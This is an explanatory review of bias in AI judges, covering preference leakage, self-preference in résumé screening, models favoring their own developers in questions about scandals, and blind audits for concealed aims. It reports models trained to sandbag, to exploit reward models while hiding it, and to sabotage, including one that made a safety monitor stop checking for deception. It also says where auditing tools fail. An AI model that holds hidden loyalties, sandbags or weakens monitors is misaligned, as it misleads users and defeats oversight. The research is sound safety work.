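Suppose Alder's student competes with Birch's. Alder's student wins 60% of comparisons when Alder judges and 40% when Birch judges, an average of 50%. Its win rate with its own teacher as judge is 10 points above that average, or 20% higher. Birch's student wins 60% when Birch judges and 40% when Alder judges, which also gives 20%, so the leakage score is 20%.

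| Teachers and judges | Score for Mistral students | Score for Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

If the students are equally good and the judges equally biased, a score of 23.6% means a student wins about 62% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 38% when the other teacher does. That is a large effect for judges that didn't write any of the answers.

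However, the score can't show which judge is responsible. Suppose the Birch judge is fair and splits its verdicts 50–50, while the Alder judge gives Alder's student 70%. The score is then about 21%, almost the same as when both judges were biased. All the high scores in the table involve Gemini, so much of the effect could come from the Gemini judge alone. The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 may mean that neither judge favored its own student, or that both preferred the same student by a similar amount. The third judge's verdicts, which the score leaves out, could help to answer both questions.

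### How the preference spreads

Li and colleagues examined what affects the score, using the Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair. The score was lower when the judge was less closely related to the model that wrote the data.

| Relationship between the judge and the writer of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, new prompts | 22.3% |
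| Same family, closely related versions | 8.9% |
| Same family, more distant versions | 2.8% |

To test inheritance, the researchers trained a new Mistral model on answers written by each student. The new models were never trained on anything GPT-4o or Gemini wrote, but the score was nearly as high as for the first students. Similarly, Birch could buy training data from a supplier without knowing that the supplier's model had learned from Alder's, and an Alder judge might then overrate Birch's assistant.

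Li and colleagues also mixed the teacher's answers with text from people or other models. The score rose with the teacher's share, and they found no threshold below which the effect disappeared. The score fell to 5.2% when students learned only which of two answers the teacher preferred, instead of copying its answers. Showing a student four of the teacher's answers in the prompt, without training it on them, produced no leakage.

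To find out what the judges were responding to, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' answers while keeping the meaning. This is closer to a causal test than comparing perplexities, because it changes the text itself. With a newer Gemini model as the judge, the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when the rewriting removed the original style, to 9.8% when it removed the formatting, and to 11.2% when it changed the wording. For the Llama and Gemini pair, changing style or formatting reduced the score from 18.8% to about 14.5%, while changing the wording had almost no effect.

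Style and formatting therefore probably cause part of the leakage. But the rewriting may also have made good answers worse or bad ones better, which could by itself bring the judges' verdicts closer together. About half of the effect remained in the first pair and more than three quarters in the second, so the students may also have learned something less visible, such as which points to include in an answer.

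### Why preference leakage is hard to detect

Evaluators can look for self-preference by checking whether the same company made the judge and the model that wrote the answer. With preference leakage, the companies may be different, so excluding a judge from rating its own developer's models won't help. Developers also rarely disclose whose output they trained on.

Asking judges to identify answers from their own students doesn't help either. When Li and colleagues tested this, the three judges were right 41% to 53% of the time when they saw one answer and 30% to 52% when they saw two. Guessing would give about 50%. Yet the answers contained clear traces of their origin. A small text classifier trained on examples from all three Mistral or Qwen students identified the student that wrote an answer 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

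This is evidence against self-recognition as a general explanation, since judges favored students whose work they couldn't identify. It doesn't rule out Panickssery and colleagues' claim that models sometimes favor their own text because they recognize it. A model may also react to something in a text without being able to report it.

The bias was smallest on math questions and larger on writing and programming. It is harder to find with an answer key because it is strongest where quality is a matter of judgment. Li and colleagues looked for signs of it on a public leaderboard. With a version of GPT-4 as the judge, three Vicuna models, which they count among GPT-4's students, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher than in human votes, and the judge itself ranked one place higher. With only four models, such small differences could have many other causes.

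The favoritism in these experiments arose without anyone training a judge to show it. Li and colleagues left the judges unchanged and only trained other models on the judges' answers, as companies do to improve an assistant. That was enough to create a lasting preference for particular models.

### What the causes have in common

Each of these causes works through something in the text or its label, and such features can have a strong effect. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik compared five judges from four developers and measured style bias between 0.10 and 0.76, mostly in favor of text with headings, bold type and lists over plain prose. Position bias was no more than 0.04.

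None of the results requires a judge to be trying to help itself or its developer. Any model whose output has the features the judge favors can benefit. If Birch trained its assistant to write like Alder's, an Alder judge would probably favor it more, even though that would hurt Alder. In the KAIST study, another model's selection scored as high as the judge's own when it carried the judge's label.

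A planted loyalty doesn't have to depend on such features. If someone rewrote a Birch reply in Alder's style but kept its recommendation of Birch's shopping app, a judge that merely favors Alder's style would raise the reply's score, while a judge loyal to Alder's business could still reject it.

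## Evidence from hiring tools and from questions about a model's own maker

A judge that favors Alder's style and a judge that protects Alder's business will usually give the same verdict on a reply written by an Alder model. To tell the two biases apart, researchers need cases that involve only one of them. A developer has little stake in which applicant gets a job interview, so a judge's choice between résumés mostly shows which kind of text it favors. A model's answers to questions about a scandal at its own developer show whether it favors the developer's interests. Only this second bias resembles a planted loyalty, which also favors a particular party's interests.

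### Résumés with AI-written summaries

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written before AI writing tools became common. Nine models each read every résumé without its opening summary and wrote a new summary of 30 to 80 words. A judge then compared two summaries of the same applicant, one it had written and one written by the applicant or another model, and chose the stronger candidate.

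The bias is the percentage of pairs in which a judge chose its own summary minus the percentage in which it chose the other. When the other summary was written by a human, GPT-4o's bias was 97.6 points, so it chose its own about 98.8% of the time.

The new summaries may simply have been better. Xu and colleagues used a regression to control for features of the writing, such as length, tone, grammar and overlap with the rest of the résumé. It estimates β, the effect of the judge having written a summary, and converts it into a bias:

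bias = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1)

For GPT-4o, β was 2.305, which gives a bias of 82 points. The six most capable models had biases between 67 and 82 points, while Mistral 7B had 28 and the smallest Llama model had none.

These features measure style better than substance. One applicant's own summary mentioned a friendly attitude and a wish to work in customer service. GPT-4o's version added a degree, two languages and several earlier jobs, all taken from the rest of the résumé. The judges saw only the summaries, so they had good reason to prefer the one with more qualifications. Xu and colleagues therefore ran a version in which they told the models to polish the applicants' own summaries without adding or removing facts. GPT-4o's bias fell from 82 to 49 points and Llama 3.3 70B's from 79 to 69, so extra facts can explain only part of the bias.

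Xu and colleagues also recruited 18 people, who each compared 30 pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries, even when the human raters preferred the applicant's. But the raters had a different task, which was to choose the summary that better represented the full résumé. They could open the résumé, so they could penalize exaggerations that the models could not detect.

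### Self-preference or a taste for AI writing

A judge that prefers its own summaries to human ones may prefer AI-written summaries in general, as the models in Żatuchin's analysis favored GPT-4's product descriptions. Comparisons between models can show whether the preference is that general. In the table, a positive number means the judge favored its own summaries after controls for writing features.

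| Judge | Against human summaries | Against GPT-4o's | Against DeepSeek-V3's | Against Llama 3.3 70B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +81.9 | – | −17.9 | +4.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +71.6 | +12.0 | – | +15.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +78.9 | −3.4 | +1.9 | – |

The preferences between models were much smaller, and some models favored another model's summaries over their own. DeepSeek-V3 favored its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12 points, but GPT-4o favored DeepSeek-V3's over its own by 18 points. Both judges preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries, so a crossed panel of the two would show no self-preference.

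None of the three judges had a statistically significant preference for its own summaries over another model's, relative to the human raters' choices, but the test was too small to rule one out. For Llama against GPT-4o, the estimated bias was 13 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −22 to +47.

The same distinction matters for the study's best-known result, a simulation of hiring in 24 occupations. In each run, each of five applicants entered twice, once with their own summary and once with a summary written by the judge's model. The judge shortlisted four of the ten entries, so an unbiased judge would choose two of each kind, on average. Xu and colleagues report that entries with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than those with the applicant's own. The advantage was largest in sales and accounting and smallest in agriculture and automotive work.

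The advantage may be larger than that wording suggests, because the paper's chart shows the AI summaries' share of the shortlist minus the human summaries' share. With a gap of 60 points, AI summaries took 80% of the places and human summaries took 20%, so an AI summary was four times as likely to be shortlisted. With a gap of 23 points, it was about 1.6 times as likely.

But the simulation did not include summaries by other models. With GPT-4o as the judge, an applicant who used DeepSeek-V3 might have done at least as well as one who used GPT-4o. The main disadvantage may therefore come from writing without AI rather than from using a different model from the judge.

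### Two remedies for hiring tools

Xu and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the preference for AI summaries over human ones. One was to tell the judge not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written a résumé. The other was to take a majority vote among the judge and two small Llama models that showed little self-preference.

| Judge | Original bias | With the instruction | With majority voting |
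|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The instruction worked well for Llama but left most of the bias in the other two judges. Voting worked better for all three, though perhaps partly by making the verdicts more random. If the two small models chose at random, they would agree half the time and settle the result without the main judge. The main judge would decide only the remaining cases, which would halve its bias, from 82 to 41 points for GPT-4o. The smallest Llama model did choose almost at random, since neither authorship nor the writing features predicted its choices. Voting might therefore give an employer a fairer but less accurate shortlist, though Xu and colleagues measured only bias, not accuracy.

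### Questions about a developer's scandals

In *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), Finke and Casper tested whether models protect their developers' reputations. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, along with 25 questions. Some questions asked whether a story was accurate or how it reflected on the chief executive, and others asked whether the user should boycott the company or quit a job there. AI judges scored the language, content and completeness of each response from 1 to 5, and the average measured how favorably the response treated the company. The judges weren't told which model had written it. Finke and Casper preregistered the main analysis.

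Some models are kinder to every company, and some scandals are worse than others. The analysis separates these effects in much the same way as a crossed panel:

score = average + model + story + judge + question + θ × d + error

Here d is ½ when the story is about the model's own developer and −½ when it isn't, so θ is the extra favor that a model shows its developer. Finke and Casper rescaled θ to run from −1 to 1, where a model at 1 would always be as favorable as possible to its developer and as unfavorable as possible to the others. The last column converts θ back to points on the judges' scale.

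| Developer | θ (95% confidence interval) | Points on the 1–5 scale |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | +0.148 (0.135 to 0.161) | +0.59 |
| DeepSeek | +0.082 (0.065 to 0.099) | +0.33 |
| Anthropic | +0.047 (0.031 to 0.064) | +0.19 |
| OpenAI | +0.036 (0.023 to 0.048) | +0.14 |
| Alibaba | +0.004 (−0.015 to 0.022) | +0.02 |
| Meta | −0.003 (−0.017 to 0.012) | −0.01 |
| Google | −0.011 (−0.025 to 0.002) | −0.04 |

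Finke and Casper found that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI clearly favored their developers. When they randomly reshuffled the data a million times, they almost never got effects this large. They found no clear favoritism in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google.

In one of the most favorable responses, Claude Opus 4.7 read a blog post about a customer who had waited over a month for Anthropic to fix a billing problem, and advised the user to keep the subscription. A reader could easily consider that advice sensible, and most responses were less favorable. Finke and Casper needed thousands of responses to measure the pattern, including about 4,600 from Anthropic's three models.

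The effect varied between models from the same company. DeepSeek V3.2 had a θ of 0.133, compared with 0.048 for the newer V4 Pro. At all four companies, the newest model was the least biased, but the difference at OpenAI was negligible (0.031 for GPT-5.5 and 0.032 for GPT-4o). Finke and Casper suggest that newer models may really be less biased, that they may be better at recognizing a test, or that the pattern may be a coincidence.

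The analysis has no reference score for how harshly each company deserved to be treated. If other developers' models were too hard on xAI, a fair Grok model would look biased. The results for DeepSeek and Alibaba also depend on relatively few stories.

All the models sometimes doubted that the stories were real. A keyword search found signs of such doubt in 22% of the Anthropic models' responses about Anthropic and 9% of their responses about other companies. A model might doubt a story that describes events after the model's training data ended. Adjusting for that cutoff lowered Anthropic's θ only from 0.047 to 0.045, so the cutoff doesn't seem to explain the overall result.

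Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 also sometimes told the user that Anthropic had made them and that the user should treat their analysis with caution. No other model in the study did this. Such disclosures let the user allow for the bias, so someone who planted a secret loyalty in a model would want to prevent them.

Finke and Casper don't know why the favoritism exists. A company might have trained it deliberately. It might have arisen by accident, for example from employees' positive writing about the company in the training data. Or a model might have developed the goal of protecting its developer without anyone teaching it to. Anthropic's published guidelines for Claude ask it to be even-handed on political topics, but also to be quite cautious about actions that could harm Anthropic's reputation. A model could learn from that instruction to defend Anthropic, even if nobody wanted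 it to downplay bad news. The responses fit all of these explanations, so even a precise measurement of the favoritism did not show whether it was deliberate.

### Whether judges protect their developers

The scandal study measured favoritism in models that answered questions. Finke and Casper also checked whether the judges that scored the answers favored their own developers, and found no sign of it for any of the seven companies, with estimates ranging from −0.005 to +0.016.

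They find this unsurprising because a biased judge would have had to identify which company's model wrote each response. But their check compared a judge's scores for responses about its own developer with its scores for responses about other companies. The prompt named the company in the story, so a judge could have favored its developer without identifying who wrote the response.

Still, the scoring task gave the judges little opportunity to help their developers. They rated how favorable a response was, and misreporting that would not clearly benefit the developer. A more revealing test would have a judge choose the better of two responses, one that criticizes the judge's developer and one that makes excuses for it.

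*The Quiet Bundling* also reports a negative result, from a test of two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.3. When the agents reviewed code, they did not rate their own company's code more favorably.

### Recommendations and forecasts

Favoritism toward a developer may be more visible when a model recommends products. *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* compared the rankings that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave competing AI products with those products' benchmark results. The models placed their own companies' products 0.2 positions higher than the benchmark results justified. Benchmarks don't measure everything that matters to a user, so some of this small gap may be reasonable. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar bias in the code that models write. Such a bias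 could make programmers more dependent on the developer's other services.

Models don't always favor their own developer. In an experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), models read a social media post that tagged an AI company, then estimated the probability that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035. Claude Opus 4.7's estimate was about 3.2% higher when the post tagged Anthropic than when it tagged another company. Estimates from GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 showed no change when the post tagged OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was about 3.9% lower when the post tagged Google. Google's models showed no favoritism toward Google in this experiment or in the scandal study.

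Some of this favoritism may depend on what a model is told about itself. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told models which model they were, and the models favored whichever identity they were given. A company that leaves the model's name out of the prompt might therefore see less favoritism than a consumer who uses the developer's own app.

### Anthropic's test of its own judges

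Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, includes a self-preference test. According to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of the card, the test measures whether Claude models score a transcript higher when told that Claude wrote it. For Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, the label added less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, showed measurable favoritism, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell in between.

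This is a useful test for a company whose AI monitors decide which transcripts people read. The bias seems small compared with the effect of labels in the KAIST study, although the tasks were very different.

But a test that changes only the label can't detect a preference for Claude's writing when it is unlabeled. It also doesn't measure whether Claude protects Anthropic's interests. To test that, Anthropic could have Claude score pairs of equally good transcripts, one in which an assistant reports wrongdoing by Anthropic and one in which it reports wrongdoing by a competitor.

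## Audits of models trained to hold a concealed aim

Someone investigating a planted loyalty may not know which party to test for, or whether there is a loyalty at all, whereas someone testing whether Claude protects Anthropic knows which company to ask about. Researchers study this problem with blind audits, in which one team trains a model to pursue an undisclosed aim and a second team tries to discover it. The first team knows the aim, so it can check the second team's answer.

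Suppose researchers ran a blind audit on copies of the retailer's judge. One team would train a copy to favor replies that recommend Alder's shopping app and leave the others fair. The auditors would then try to work out which copy is disloyal and whom it favors. They might identify the copy but not the beneficiary, for example if they noticed its odd verdicts on refund requests but didn't connect them to Alder.

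An auditor's chances of finding a concealed aim depend partly on what the auditor can examine. The retailer can only send the judge text and read its replies. The judge's developer can also search the training data, train the judge further to see how it changes, and read its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

### An aim that three of four teams found

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the judges that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this. Three of four human auditing teams discovered the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

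Anthropic later gave the same challenge to an AI agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and use tools for interpreting its activations. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent succeeded in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first idea, and running many copies and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Searching the training data and interpreting the activations were both key to success. Anthropic's researchers had used this challenge while developing the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

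One of the target model's habits was recommending bottled water too often. An auditor could notice this without realizing that the model did it to please a reward model. The method in *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also uncovered habits without the aim behind them. They trained a small add-on using hundreds of models with known behaviors. When they attached it to another model derived from the same original, that model tended to describe what its further training had taught it. A reconstruction of the model from the Anthropic challenge revealed 16 of its 52 trained habits with the add-on and 2 without it, but never stated the aim that connected them.

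A similar audit of the retailer's judge might find that it rewards replies for mentioning an app and penalizes them for giving a phone number. The retailer would know that something was wrong, but it would still have to work out that both biases help Alder.

### What different tools can find

AuditBench allows a much larger comparison, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviors and have learned not to reveal it when asked. Two of the behaviors resemble evaluator loyalty. One is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and the other is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally.

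The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could write 25,000 tokens per audit and then had to make ten guesses about the hidden behavior. Another AI model counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated each audit 16 times with each set of tools.

| What the investigator could do besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 35.5% |
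| Have the model continue raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Have the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Write the start of the model's replies, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Use any one of these techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Read summaries of conversations run by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Alter the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

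The techniques worked better than ordinary chat only when the helper wrote the prompts, up to 100 varied ones at a time. This was partly because the investigator seldom used the techniques well on its own. In two thirds of the audits where the investigator could have the model continue raw text, it never tried to.

Some tools made the investigator less effective by giving it false leads. Altering a model's activations often produced admissions of faults the model didn't have, and the investigator spent its time on those. Tools for reading activations helped with some models, but none did as well overall as the three techniques that used a helper.

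The favoritism toward Anthropic researchers shows how an auditor can find out whom a model favors. The investigator rarely discovered it through chat alone, and none of the tools that read or alter activations helped. When a helper had the models write the user's messages, they wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the models treated people from different AI companies and identified the favoritism in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another.

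Sheshadri and colleagues made four versions of every behavior, combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to reveal it. Both versions in this example used the less effective training against revealing the behavior. The average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% on the easiest version and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest version, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which version best represents the difficulty of auditing future models.

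The scoring is also generous, because an investigator succeeds if only one of its ten guesses is right. A retailer that accused ten companies of corrupting its judge would have learned little, even if one of them had done it. And because every model in AuditBench has a hidden behavior, the success rates don't show how often the investigator would report one in a model that has none.

Shenoy and colleagues also tested their add-on on AuditBench, where it raised the investigator's success rate to 59%. The next best tool in their comparison reached 53%, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for their own best tool, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The add-on works less well if the original model the auditors built it from already had the behavior. In a test of two behaviors, the share of responses that revealed them fell from 22–26% to 8–10%. If Alder had planted a loyalty before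 releasing a model, an outsider building such a tool from the released version would face this harder case.

### Accusing innocent models

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute and two partner organizations, ran a blind audit for sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability on tests. The auditors received five models, of which two were sandbagging and three were not.

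In the first phase, the auditors spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, questioning the models and examining their activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They identified one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged the three that were not sandbagging, whose harmless quirks looked suspicious. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They classified two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from coin flips.

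Training on a single correct example restored the performance of every sandbagging model, including the one the auditors had missed. But it also improved some of the models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose. Five models and one team of auditors are too few to give a reliable error rate, but the result does show that experts with access to a model's internals can spend weeks of combined work and still accuse the wrong models.

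Shenoy and colleagues later attached their add-on to the two sandbagging models, which then described some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of their responses. Comparable models that weren't sandbagging described it in 15.8%. This difference could help an auditor choose which models to investigate, but a description of sandbagging is, on its own, weak evidence that a model is sandbagging.

Pressing a model to confess creates the same problem. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor that didn't know what it was looking for read models' answers to direct questions. With 50 answers per model, it exactly identified the hidden behavior 62% of the time. But when the prompt forbade models to deny having a goal, the auditor rarely cleared those that had no hidden behavior. Most of its false findings were vague, harmless-sounding goals that could fit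 almost any model. A vague finding about a judge, such as "it prefers certain companies," would be just as hard to refute.

### Anthropic's test of its own audit

Developers also use audits to decide whether a model is safe to release. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. Part of the evidence was that the company's audits before release had found no sign of sabotage.

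*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those audits would notice sabotage. It used three versions of a Claude model trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two innocent versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who normally works on these audits then had two hours to classify the five models, and he classified them all correctly. He put the chance that a model was trying to harm the company above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each innocent model.

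The automated agent's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent almost always identified the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but left that evidence out when it summarized thousands of them. The researcher found the other two by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

This was easier than finding a planted loyalty. The researcher knew what kind of behavior to look for and which company it would harm, so he only had to decide whether each model was a saboteur. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide, and some of their acts were blatant. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one model made it stop checking for deception.

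A disloyal judge could favor one provider without doing anything blatant, because picking the Alder reply over an equally good Birch reply looks like an ordinary close call. Treutlein and colleagues expect sabotage that resembles honest mistakes to be much harder to detect. Auditors might have to compare a model's average performance across tasks, which their automated agents had not yet done effectively. One innocent model gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor, but the researcher looked for more evidence against it and found none. Even an indefensible verdict therefore doesn't establish that a judge is disloyal.

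### Who can look, and for whom

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) tested planted favoritism directly. Auditors without access to a model's internals or training data detected its secret loyalty only when they knew whom it served, and rarely even then. An AI monitor that screened the training data flagged some of the examples that had instilled the loyalty.

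That is a serious limitation for the retailer, which has no access to its judge's training data and may not suspect any particular beneficiary. Professional auditors are often in a similar position. According to *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), outside auditors can generally only exchange text with a model before its release.

Some auditors get other kinds of evidence. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, the company gave it an unredacted copy and a draft of an internal review, answered written questions and let it interview key employees. Interviews and internal documents might reveal a planted loyalty that conversations with the model would not, especially if several people knew about it, but they are less useful if one employee acted alone.

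The developer has the best access, but its interest in looking depends on who planted the loyalty. Alder would have strong reason to search its training data if an intruder had corrupted its judge to favor Birch. But if Alder's own executives had ordered the judge to favor Alder, the employees best placed to find the evidence would be working for the executives who wanted it hidden.

### Research models and real judges

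Models built for research may be easier to expose than a real disloyal judge. Researchers usually train a finished model briefly on one behavior, which can leave clear traces in its activations. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a behavior that developed more gradually might be harder to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that audit results vary considerably with how researchers trained the target, and that it is unclear whether they apply to behaviors that arise naturally. A deliberate loyalty might resemble the behaviors in research models more than an accidental one would, since someone would have trained it on purpose. But that person could take more time and care than researchers who need dozens of models.

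Some research models are also harder to expose because they show their trained behavior only weakly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to bring it out, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. Only seven passed. These appear to be the smaller Qwen versions rather than the Llama models in the main AuditBench results, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that all their Llama models showed their behaviors more than the untrained model did. Still, an auditor can't be expected to find a behavior that a model seldom shows. A judge that favored Alder that weakly would be hard to catch, but it would also help Alder less.

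It is also uncertain whether these models conceal anything the way a person would. *Did you lie?* (2026) surveyed publicly available research models and found that none came with strong enough evidence that it held the belief it was supposed to be lying about. A model may deny a habit because it has learned to produce denials, without representing the habit as a secret. Tools that look for signs of lying could then fail on such a model but work on a more capable one that plans its deception.

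The investigators may be unrepresentative too. Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model when AuditBench appeared, and a stronger investigator with more time might avoid some of its mistakes, such as ignoring useful tools. But Taylor and colleagues' auditors were human specialists, and their result is a reason not to expect too much improvement.

None of the models in these audits worked mainly as a judge. The closest was the one that praised Anthropic researchers, since giving feedback on someone's work is a form of judging. The UK AI Security Institute has published its own version of that model, which *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses to test methods of detecting deception. But this model writes its feedback in full sentences, and the techniques that worked best on AuditBench require the target to write freely. Auditors could use them on a chat model that serves as a judge, if they can query it outside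 the judging prompt, but not on a reward model that returns only a number.

In another respect, a judge is easier to audit than a chatbot. An auditor can change only which company each reply helps and count the verdicts, without needing a confession. The result directly identifies the company that benefits, as long as it is on the auditor's list.

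## Trials of ways to correct the bias

If an auditor proves that a judge favors Alder, the retailer still needs a fair verdict. It could change what the judge reads, replace or retrain the judge, add other judges, or correct the results with human ratings. Researchers have tried all of these methods on accidental favoritism.

The easiest remedy is to hide which model wrote each answer. This removes the effect of labels, but on the clinical questions the judges were about as biased without names as with them. Most judges also still favored their own code when they graded with yes-or-no rubrics.

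### Rewording the answers

If a judge prefers its own wording, changing the words should reduce its self-preference. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports that replacing words with synonyms did this. The researchers then had the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer so that both answers would sound like its own. They expected the bias to shrink further, but the judge recognized its own answer more often and was more likely to choose it when it was worse.

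They conclude that a judge favors answers it agrees with as well as answers in its own style, and that agreement becomes the main reason for its preference once the difference in style is gone. Suppose an Alder judge has wrongly calculated the kettle refund as $36, and Birch's reply correctly says $34. Rewriting Birch's reply in Alder's words leaves the amounts as the main difference, and the judge still treats $36 as correct. The paraphrase might also have made the competitor's answer worse, which would lead the judge to prefer its own.

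Rewording therefore reduces the bias only as far as the bias comes from style, and only if the new version keeps the quality of the original. In the preference leakage experiments, rewriting the answers removed only part of the bias.

### Choosing a stronger judge

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 100 AlpacaEval questions in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. To avoid paying for human ratings, they looked for pairs of answers so close in quality that a fair judge would have no reason to favor its own.

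Two benchmark judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10 on five criteria. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. In one such pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both recommended cleaning a showerhead with a bag of vinegar, and their answers scored 9.25 and 9.375.

Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones, in both orders. Yang and colleagues also had it compare pairs of other models' answers, after designating one answer in each pair as the target:

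self-preference = share of pairs where it chose its own answer both times − share of other pairs where it chose the target both times

The second share is a baseline for judges whose choices change with the order. The target is arbitrary, so a fair judge that never changed its choice would pick it in about half of the pairs. If the order changed the judge's choice in 20% of pairs, it would pick the target in about half of the remaining 80%, or about 40% of all pairs.

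The researchers also tested whether each model could judge at all, using 100 pairs whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points. The table shows six of the 20 models.

| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Self-preference (points) | Accuracy on clear-cut pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 | 87% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 | 81% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 47.6% | 35.2% | +12.4 | 85% |
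| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 | 82% |
| Kimi-Dev-72B | 12.5% | 24.2% | −11.7 | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 | 84% |

Eight models clearly favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. The results don't show a consistent link between a model's strength and its bias, although according to the paper's introduction, stronger models often have a larger bias. Of the 13 models with at least 80% accuracy on the clear-cut pairs, six favored themselves by more than 8 points, four favored others by more than 8 points, and three were close to neutral. Across all 20 models, the correlation between accuracy and self-preference is about 0.17, which could easily be due to chance. Choosing a stronger judge therefore doesn't guarantee fairness, but it doesn't reliably make the bias worse either.

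Yang and colleagues say that subtracting the baseline removes general tastes, such as a preference for long answers. But as in *Play Favorites*, a judge that prefers long answers and also writes them would still seem to favor itself, because the arbitrary target is as likely to be the shorter answer as the longer one. The subtraction mainly corrects for inconsistency. To separate taste from self-preference, the researchers could have checked how often other judges chose the same answers.

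The benchmark scores are also noisy. The two benchmark judges differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, about twice the difference that Yang and colleagues treated as negligible. As a check, three experts grouped 1,000 answers by quality. Their grouping matched the automated classification for 79.8% of pairs, which is reasonable because the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult cases. The automated scoring cost $77.81, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human ratings.

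The results by type of task are less reliable. For Gemma 3 27B on text generation, one table gives a self-preference of −12 points and another gives +11.7. The task can still matter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored its own code in the rubric study but favored other models' answers in this one.

### Scoring one criterion at a time

Yang and colleagues also tested a remedy that requires only a new prompt. The judge chooses the better answer on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity), and the answer chosen on at least three of them wins. This should make it harder for one feature, such as familiar formatting, to decide the comparison.

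In a trial on the four models with the largest self-preference, the correction reduced this bias by an average of 31.5%. LongCat's fell by 69.9%, from 30.7 points to about 9, so the average reduction for the other three was at most about 19%. The judges remained about as good as before at recognizing clearly better answers. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning before choosing didn't work as well, and sometimes slightly increased the bias.

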